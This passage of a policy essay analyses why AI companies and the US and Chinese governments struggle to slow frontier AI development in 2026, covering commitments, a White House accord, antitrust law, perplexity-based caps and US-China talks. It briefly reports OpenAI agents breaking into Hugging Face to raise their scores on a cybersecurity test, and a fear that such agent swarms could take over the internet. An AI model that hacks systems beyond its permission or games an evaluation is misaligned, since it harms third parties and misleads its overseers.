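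Those contracts bind a company whether or not its chief executive has mentioned a race. In the earlier notation, they raise $P_0$, the penalty that a leader who had kept quiet would face for slowing down. His statements to investors add a further penalty. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to list its shares. Shareholders who bought on that forecast would have a grievance if the company chose to grow slowly.

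Employees can punish a company by leaving, and so far the best-known departures have pushed towards caution. Amodei's call for a slowdown came days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). But employees also own shares, and Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* predicted in June that Anthropic's stock market listing would create "an unfathomable amount of employee wealth". The people who worry most about the technology may therefore also lose a lot of money if it slows down.

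Customers and public officials can sue AI companies over racing or over agreeing to slow down. In June Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of harming people in an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". In September four customers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they had agreed to slow down.

Rivals matter more immediately to a company than to a state, because a company that pauses can lose customers to its competitors within a month.

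### "If we stop, someone less careful wins"

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December. The email became public years later in a lawsuit between them.

Leaders have made nearly the same argument since, but about different careless rivals. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic in 2021 with the idea that people worried about safety should be among those building the most capable models. By January 2026 he was mainly worried about governments. Semafor summarised him as writing that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In November Altman and Brockman defended shared rules by arguing that cautious companies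 would otherwise fall behind.

An example with invented numbers shows why the argument appeals to people who sincerely fear AI. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and the risk of disaster depends on which one does and how rushed it is.

| What happens | Chance the careful company is first | Risk if it is | Risk if the careless one is | Overall risk |
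|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Careful company stops, rival races on | 0% | – | 20% | 20% |
| Careful company stops, rival slows because it has less to copy | 0% | – | 14% | 14% |
| Both slow down | 50% | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |

If the careful company stops and its rival is unaffected, the risk rises from 15 to 20 percent. This is the only argument for carrying on, and it is a reasonable one. It is weaker if the rival has been relying on the leader's discoveries, as Arbel and Tokson think followers in AI do. In that case, with the numbers in the table, stopping alone slightly reduces the risk, to 14 percent. The argument also requires the company to be right that it is more careful than its rival, and OpenAI and Anthropic cannot both be right about that.

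Slowing down together carries by far the lowest risk. This makes the companies' argument different from Trump's "whoever wins AI wins", which gives no reason ever to stop. A chief executive who says he races only because others do has also told everyone that he would slow down if they did. If his rivals credibly offered to slow down, his own argument would leave him no acceptable reason to refuse, so rhetorical entrapment would favour restraint.

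He can get out of this by naming another rival. An American company that reaches an agreement with every other American company can still point to China.

### Promises to stop

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

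This commitment is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI decides which projects count as safety-conscious and how close they are to building AGI. OpenAI can always say that the condition has not been met, so an outsider cannot show that it has broken the charter. By late 2026 Anthropic had matched OpenAI in Parekh's comparison of model scores and passed it in revenue, but the two were still competing hard.

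Anthropic made a promise that was easier to check. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

In June, Anthropic argued that the world needed "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. It worried that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, might come before most institutions were ready. Transformer reported the appeal in the same issue as the company's confidential filing to go public. Within four months, Anthropic had gone from promising to stop by itself to asking for a way for everyone to stop. Anyone who accepts the less-careful-rival argument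 can hold both positions, but the second doesn't require the company to do anything until somebody else acts.

OpenAI took a similar position that month, when Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder. The previous autumn, the company had set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028.

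Then, in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to improve their scores on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Pachocki later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

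Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on safety standards, called such pauses a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. A company that pauses by choice can resume at any time, and its rivals learn of the pause or the restart only if the company tells them.

### Amodei changes course

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, could take over the entire internet.

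He also explained his earlier opposition to a pause. He argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Newer models were capable enough, and an extra year or two to study them would be worth a lot. This was a sensible way to change position, whether or not he intended it that way. In the 2014 experiment on broken threats, the penalty for backing down disappeared when the president cited new information.

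His plan has three steps, and only the first commits Anthropic to act alone. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, as some banking supervisors already have inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

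Anthropic did not promise to delay training its next model. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and that coordinated pacing would preserve both commercial advantage and America's lead. He still warned that declining to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He kept the race argument but allowed for a slower race if it was coordinated.

Embedded evaluators could make later promises easier to believe, though. If outsiders can see training runs as they happen, a rival doesn't have to take Anthropic's word that it has slowed down.

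### The accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after his essay, Amodei signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch but are not listed as signers.

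The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls" and to have an independent external auditor check that they work. A committee of each company's board would review what the auditors and the company's own staff found. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls include monitoring what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and preventing them from hacking other systems.

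None of this limits how fast anyone develops AI. Duball also notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding", and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026) reported that he told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". Under this accord, a company that catches a rival cheating can do little except complain in public.

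The signers also wanted different things. Amodei had called for a slowdown that month, while Huang and Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI, but all of them could accept audits. That same day, Altman said on television that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", and the day before, his company had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). The accord did not require this pacing, which was OpenAI's own choice.

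Still, the accord makes it somewhat easier for the companies to justify spending time and money on inspection, since they can say that the president asked for it. The text also says that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. Afterwards Amodei spoke of making sure "we can win" the race "and win safely". Someone who wanted to slow down could defend an audit in those terms, but would find it harder to defend a year's delay.

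### Punishing the company that promised most

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's organisers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the commitments the company had dropped in February. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

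This looks like an inconsistency cost. People who disagree about how fast AI should develop can agree that a company should do what it says. OpenAI had also set out to automate AI research, and its agents had broken into another company's systems, yet the statement singled out Anthropic. One difference is that Anthropic had made a clearer promise and built its reputation on keeping it.

Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, when criticism would get the most attention. Some signers may dislike what the company does, as the British public disliked the Suez war. They could have cited the February decision because it was convenient, and would have signed anyway.

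Anthropic suffered no obvious financial punishment. Eight days after the statement, Parekh put the company's value a third above the $900 billion that Transformer had reported in June. Anthropic may have lost potential recruits or the goodwill of regulators, which its share price would not reflect immediately. But the signers could withhold little that Anthropic needed, so they had less power over it than voters have over a president.

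Other companies may also learn from the episode to promise less. OpenAI's charter leaves the judgement to OpenAI and has done it little harm, whereas Anthropic wrote a sentence that its critics could quote against it. Leaders in the crises that Snyder and Diesing studied kept their threats vague for much the same reason.

### Employees ask for help

The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* offered a way to support slowing down without anyone having to go first. Its signers wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They wanted Washington to help build tools that Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described as a means of slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary".

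The letter therefore asks for an option to slow down and leaves open whether to use it. This helps explain how it attracted people with so much to lose, including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Clark, himself a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 467* that such statements are essential for solving what he called a giant collective action problem. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, went further than the letter, saying that people had to coordinate to slow down "to survive".

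An employee who signs takes a smaller risk than a chief executive who stops training, but signatures from several companies give the management of each evidence that its rivals' staff are worried too. If they are, a company that slowed down would be less likely to lose its best people to one that did not.

### A limit with a number

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a more specific way to slow down together, through industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November. Companies would agree not to pass a given level of capability until they could show adequate safeguards, and they could loosen the limits as safety methods improved.

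A model reads a text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next. Let $p_i$ be the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came. Its average loss over $n$ fragments, and its perplexity, are

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

OpenAI's loss, for which lower values mean better prediction, was about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1, which means GPT-3.5's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely options.

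A number like this would make an unusually good commitment. If a company promised to stay above a loss of 0.70 and then trained a model that scored 0.68, any outsider who could see the score would know it had broken its word. Kennedy's deadline for the moon landing was similarly clear. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, so nobody can yet tell whether they have passed it. They also did not say who would check the limit or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

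OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains the proposal, also said that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and that countries had a growing stake in having the most capable systems. It proposed rules for a race that OpenAI expected to continue.

OpenAI did give up some secrecy by publishing its scores. Pachocki wrote that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic soon did the same. On 4 December its chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and said he was eager to work on shared measures.

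Kaplan doubted that loss alone could support a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and companies could game it. Loss covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. A company that hits a cap on pretraining could put more money into the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for answers that score well. Kaplan thought this second stage might be more dangerous. In an example The Rupture Brief takes from his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability.

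Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose over time at 52 percent of the speed of the best open models overall, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. A cap might therefore cut the speed of progress roughly in half at most. Ivanov warned that the result might not carry over to the leading companies, which would work harder on other methods if a cap stopped them from improving pretraining.

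Even so, halving the speed would be a large slowdown, because a year's progress would take two years. Comparing companies looks harder, because each measures its loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI isn't comparable to 0.76 at Anthropic. An outside evaluator could keep a secret test text and run every company's models on it, but each company would have to give the evaluator access. Amodei had already offered that access in September. The OpenAI proposal doesn't include it, but Kaplan's reply raises it again.

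### Whether the law forbids it

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, has banned agreements in restraint of trade since 1890. Two airlines that agree to fly fewer planes are probably breaking it, and customers who sue successfully can collect three times their losses. A judge could see an agreement between AI companies to develop their products more slowly in much the same way.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised this problem in June, soon after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause. The customers who sued in September built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They quoted Amodei, who had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman, who had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,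 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) reported the claim that a slowdown could harm people who pay for the companies' services.

The suit may well fail, since praising a rival's essay is very different from signing a deal with him. But it puts executives in an awkward position, because publicly declaring a slowdown makes it more embarrassing to speed up again and also gives plaintiffs evidence.

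Companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed another way to structure safety talks.

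The companies were worried about the law before they wanted to slow down. When *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) appeared, Anthropic was already asking regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law allowed. The rules had also become less clear. The government had withdrawn its 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 it asked for comments on whether to replace them, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center. An article in Lawfare argues that the mere impression that officials might act can deter cautious companies from cooperating. It suggests that Congress could copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

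The lawyer Evan Miller, on the other hand, thinks the companies have more room to coordinate than the debate over a waiver implies. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes that offer different amounts of protection. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) carried a debate over whether ordinary antitrust principles were already enough to distinguish a genuine, narrow safety agreement from a cartel.

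The law is a serious obstacle to a signed cap or a shared schedule, but companies need no exemption to pause on their own, as OpenAI did, or to publish their loss curves and admit evaluators. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt the common limits individually, which might be safer than a contract. A company that has done nothing at all therefore can't reasonably blame the law.

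The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, shows that rivals can cooperate when they want to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that by April 2026 those three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copied their models' answers. Sharing this information helped all three stay ahead, so their interests didn't conflict. Sharing warnings is also legally much easier than agreeing to produce less. The companies could use the Forum to share warnings about dangerous behaviour in the same way, but agreeing on a pause through it would be far harder.

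### Why a request from the government is better cover

Suppose Google's chief executive privately promises Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that Google will delay its next model by six months. If Anthropic delays too and Google breaks the promise, Amodei has to tell his shareholders that he gave up half a year on a competitor's word. If Google keeps the promise, the two companies may have violated the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law. In either case, Meta can go ahead with its own models because it has promised nothing.

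If the government ordered every American developer to wait six months, Amodei could tell shareholders that he had no choice, and his competitors would be waiting too. His employees could not accuse him of recklessness, and his customers could not accuse him of conspiracy. The June export order, which led Anthropic to suspend two models, had a somewhat similar effect. The company lost more than two weeks of sales, but it did not have to justify backing down.

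A government order protects a company from antitrust suits better than an informal request does. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and held that tacit approval from federal officials would not have made the scheme legal. AI executives who slowed down together because a president hinted that they should could face the same problem. The Defense Production Act, however, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let firms coordinate medical supplies. No one has tested whether it could cover an AI slowdown.

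A government rule gives AI companies cover to slow down even if everyone knows they asked for it. A president who begs the UN to restrain him may look weak, but it is ordinary for a chief executive to lobby for a rule and then obey it. OpenAI has said in a policy statement on its website that the industry needs shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". But the companies lack a government willing to set such standards. Trump offered audits and promised never to "stifle" the technology.

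An American order would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. That is why Amodei's plan has a third step, and why a company that sincerely fears a less careful developer winning the race might still oppose a slowdown in the United States alone.

### Who would gain from slowing down

Karpf points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was winning. A company in the lead would naturally like everyone to stop where they are. The administration made the same accusation when it spoke of "moat-digging", and some executives have given grounds for it. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies the industry likes. Seven months later he co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits.

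Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on its design. If companies agree to a maximum level of capability, the leaders have to wait there while the others catch up. If they agree to a maximum rate of improvement, the leaders keep their lead. Expensive audits would also favour large companies, which have more revenue to pay for them. OpenAI proposes limits on the level of capability. Amodei calls for limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", which is closer to the kind that would preserve his company's lead.

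The pattern of support is some evidence for the suspicion. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leaders, have called for restraint, whereas Meta, which is behind them, has played down the danger. Nvidia has also played it down, but it sells chips to everyone and would lose from any slowdown. Musk does not fit the pattern, because he backed Amodei although his company trails both leaders. If we explain his support as an attempt to overtake the leaders while they stop, and theirs as an attempt to protect their lead, then the suspicion fits every possible position and is little help in understanding any of them.

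OpenAI paused training and published figures its competitors wanted, and Anthropic offered to let outsiders watch it work. These are real concessions, but small ones for companies worth more than a trillion dollars each. Quartz reports that Amodei has called the trillions at stake a "trap", and interprets his essay partly as a way of positioning his company. A leading company would give a stronger sign of good faith if it accepted a cap on its capabilities, with outside inspection, while it was still ahead.

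## The United States and China in 2026: public refusal, private talks

American AI companies that want to slow down need Washington to set the rules and China to slow down as well. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. That same month in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed how their countries could warn each other about dangerous AI incidents.

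A leader bound by his public statements might let his officials do quietly what he cannot be seen doing. But a president who thinks a hotline is sensible and a slowdown is foolish might act the same way.

### The Washington summit

Bessent and He met on the weekend of 19 and 20 September to prepare for a visit by Xi Jinping. The two economic teams discussed AI as well as trade, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on setting up the warning channel.

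Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On 24 September he told Trump that the two countries competed in AI but could also cooperate, and should not be on guard against each other. He wanted them to go on discussing the technology's risks and benefits and to keep it under human control. Trump replied that AI mattered to the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

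This account of the conversation comes from *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a report by Sputnik, Russia's state news agency, that seems to draw on a Chinese summary. Chinese officials probably chose which of Trump's words to pass on, and they had an interest in making him sound cooperative.

The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

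### Two texts for one agreement

The White House published its account late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives China's full list.

| | Washington's text | Beijing's text |
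|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "super intelligence", or "SI" | "AI" |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Agreement on what to call the technology | Both leaders will say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

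The two texts describe the same arrangement, apart from the names. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which suggests they counted the New York talks, or some earlier conversation, as the start of the dialogue.

The American name is misleading, because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. So the White House text does not show that the two governments have begun negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense. They could devote every session of the dialogue to fraud and hacking and still comply with the text.

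The mismatch in names probably suits both leaders. Trump can tell his supporters that Xi has adopted his word, and Chinese officials can go on saying "AI" at home. That is a mildly hopeful sign for larger agreements, since each leader can have a text written for his own audience as long as the obligations match. Separate wording would not work for a cap on capabilities, because the two sides would have to agree on exactly what they were capping.

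Neither text requires anyone to slow down or accept inspection. AI was seventh on China's list of eight results.

Neither text defines an incident, as Stan (2026) noted of the American one in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. If the channel had existed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American officials would have had to decide for themselves whether to tell Beijing. They might well have kept quiet, because a warning would also have revealed to a rival what American systems could do and where their safeguards failed.

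### What Trump refused

On 26 September, the day after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His reason for not cooperating with China on AI was that "we're leading by a lot". As of 2 October, after signing the voluntary accord with American AI companies, he was still rejecting calls to work with China on safety.

Trump's public statements mostly do not conflict with his officials' talks. He refused to slow down, merge American and Chinese efforts, or accept global rules, but he did not refuse to talk. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, set the same limit when he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The calls for cooperation on safety are harder to separate from Bessent's work, since a warning channel is a form of safety cooperation.

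The administration was also open about the talks. Bessent told the press about his proposal before Xi arrived, and the White House listed the dialogue among the president's achievements. If Trump had expected to lose support for discussing AI risks with China, his staff would presumably have said less about it.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent described a fuller agenda to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to send each other alerts, and also to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. He also wanted to avoid a misunderstanding between the two systems, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he said neither country should have illusions about their differences.

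Comparing test methods goes further than a hotline. Suppose a Chinese laboratory learns from the Americans how to check whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. It might then find a danger in its own model that it would otherwise have missed, and delay the release even though neither government had promised any delay.

A week later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

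Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year. Washington had just tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, and Jensen Huang had abruptly resigned as head of Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The two presidents were still very friendly in public (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump called Xi "my friend" and said they would never have a problem while both were in charge.

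Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed about AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to set up minimum guardrails and said Trump had spoken of a shared interest in superintelligence without defining it. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions no such agreement. It reports that Xi asked for more coordination against AI safety risks, and it quotes Trump only on other subjects.

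According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry reported that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism. Beijing wants AI cooperation and would gain from announcing a success, so its silence about guardrails is fairly good evidence that the leaders agreed to nothing new and binding. Perhaps somebody described the September arrangements as guardrails.

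It is also unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. The talks were still pending on 17 November, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention them. Bessent was due to travel to China that week, so officials could have held a session there without announcing it.

China's commerce ministry said on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had met for the first time, by video, on 13 November. No comparable announcement or published result on AI seems to have followed. Either the two sides missed their own deadline or they had nothing they wanted to make public. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

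### Trapped, convinced or bargaining

Three explanations could account for Trump's behaviour. He may privately want to slow down but fear the reaction if he goes back on his word. He may believe what he says about the race. Or he may be willing to slow down in return for concessions and be sounding unwilling so that he is offered more, much as Schelling's driver gains by throwing away the steering wheel.

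If Trump is trapped by his public talk of an AI race, we would expect him to welcome political cover and avoid new promises that would make it harder to back down. We would also expect his officials to be privately exploring real limits on AI development. The best evidence would be a private remark showing doubt.

If he believes in the race, he should accept steps that don't slow the United States down, such as a hotline, and reject the others, whoever proposes them. He should also keep protecting the American lead when no one is asking him to slow down.

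A bargainer also sounds reluctant, but he needs the other side to know what would change his mind. He should name conditions, or have his officials name them, and he should soften as he gets what he wants.

The warning channel doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations, since all three kinds of president might have agreed to it. Trump's reaction to the calls for a slowdown is better evidence. When Amodei, Altman and Musk backed a slowdown on 12 September, they offered about the best cover a trapped president could get, because he could have said that the people building the technology had asked him to act. Instead, Trump said the next day that "whoever wins AI wins".

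His remark about brakes is also evidence against entrapment, because a president looking for a way out would not normally make his promise more specific. This evidence is weaker, though, because he had just signed an agreement with China, and a trapped president might have made the same remark to reassure supporters who disliked the agreement.

Trump does not usually seem afraid to contradict himself on China. In 2025 he escalated a trade war with Beijing, but in 2026 he extended a truce and publicly praised Xi. On the Shenzhen trip he also joined Xi and Vladimir Putin in pledging a dialogue on nuclear risks, EconoTimes reported. This record suggests he could have announced a change of course on AI if he had come to think the race too dangerous.

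The bargaining explanation fits Trump's enthusiasm for deals and the chip restrictions, which Washington could offer to lift in return for something. But a president who believed in the race would also restrict chips, to stay ahead. In trade, Trump says publicly what he wants. In Shenzhen he said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers", and the two governments have agreed on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods. He has not said publicly what he would want in return for slowing AI, though his officials may have done so in private.

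Some evidence suggests that Trump may not fully believe his public position. In the Chinese account of the September talks, he wanted more cooperation on a technology that mattered to the future of humanity. Two days later he told reporters that there would be no brakes. This is the closest thing in the record to a private doubt, but it is weak evidence, because guests and hosts at summits say agreeable things and "cooperation" need not mean slowing down.

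His language also changed a little. In September he compared fears about AI to hoaxes. In Shenzhen he still opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology, but he said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management.

Someone who began by thinking the three explanations equally likely can use rough numbers to estimate how far this evidence should change their view. Each percentage is a guess at how likely an event would be if a given explanation were true.

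| What happened | If trapped | If convinced | If bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| He agreed to a warning channel | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| He passed up the cover that AI company heads offered | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| He ruled out brakes the day after the summit | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| He named no public price for slowing down | 70% | 80% | 30% |

Multiplying down each column gives 0.050 for the trapped president, 0.235 for the convinced one and 0.060 for the bargainer. Dividing each by their sum gives the updated probabilities:

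$$\text{trapped } 15\%, \quad \text{convinced } 68\%, \quad \text{bargaining } 17\%.$$

The result depends on the guesses. If a trapped president would have been as likely as a convinced one to rule out brakes, the probability of entrapment rises to about 25 percent and that of belief falls to about 59 percent. The multiplication also treats the events as independent. One attitude could have caused several of them, so the true probabilities should be closer together.

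Belief is therefore the best explanation of Trump's public refusals, but not by enough to rule out the others. The private value he puts on slowing down, $B$, is probably below $P_0$, the penalty he would face for slowing if he had never talked about a race. If so, political cover would not change his decision. A frightening accident might raise $B$ above $P_0$, and his past statements could then begin to bind him.

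His conviction could be blowback from years of race talk. But he may already have been inclined this way, since he has dismissed other warnings of disaster, such as those about global warming, as hoaxes.

### What American voters would punish

For voters to trap a president in an AI race, a slowdown would also have to anger them. If most voters favour caution, a president loses more support by racing than by backing down.

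In Chaudoin's trade experiment, a broken commitment mattered only to people with no view on the policy, which suggests when a promise to race on AI would bind a president. Suppose that 50 voters in 100 want AI to slow down, 30 want full speed and 20 have no opinion. A president who breaks his promise to race pleases 50 and annoys 30. Even if all 20 undecided voters turn against him, he breaks even. If the two camps had 40 voters each, losing the same 20 would put him 20 behind. So a promise to race constrains a president mainly when the public is closely divided over the policy.

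The midterm elections of November 2026 are poor evidence of where the public stood on the AI race. Democrats won control of Congress, but Republicans lost ground particularly in the farm states, where people had many reasons to be unhappy. Earlier complaints about data centres are no better as evidence, since someone can object to one next door and still want the United States to stay ahead of China.

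Sixteen days after the defeat, Trump was in Shenzhen opposing global rules that could restrain AI, though he could have used the local anger over data centres as a reason to slow down. George Chen, a consultant who was in the city for the summit, suggested to Ng that a farm deal with China could help Trump politically after the losses. Such a deal would not require him to change his position on AI.

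If any audience holds Trump to his talk of a race, it is probably smaller than the electorate. Technology investors, party donors and officials such as Kratsios would notice a cap on training at once, and they care about it more than most voters do. But they would probably also object to a cap from a president who had never mentioned a race, and in that case their objections would be part of $P_0$ rather than a result of his words.

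The new Congress could make a retreat easier by passing limits on AI that a president could blame on the Democrats. But because he could veto them, signing them would still look like a choice. Democrats would also have to overcome their own talk of an AI race, including Chuck Schumer's warnings about losing the lead.

### What binds Xi

Xi has publicly committed himself to a different position. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he called for shared rules and technical standards. He spoke about human control over AI at the White House in September and again in Shenzhen, where Xinhua reported that he wanted AI to "always" remain under human control. An agreement to slow down for safety would therefore look like a success for his policy.

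China's state media have also prepared the public for cooperation with the United States on AI. On 1 October, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) praised the new dialogue and urged both countries to give up zero-sum thinking. Kennedy did much less to prepare Congress before he proposed a joint flight to the moon, and he faced a revolt there within days. Xi also has no comparable legislature to persuade.

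Xi has also tied some of his own standing to the relationship. He met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. If the relationship broke down soon afterwards, the gesture would look like a misjudgement.

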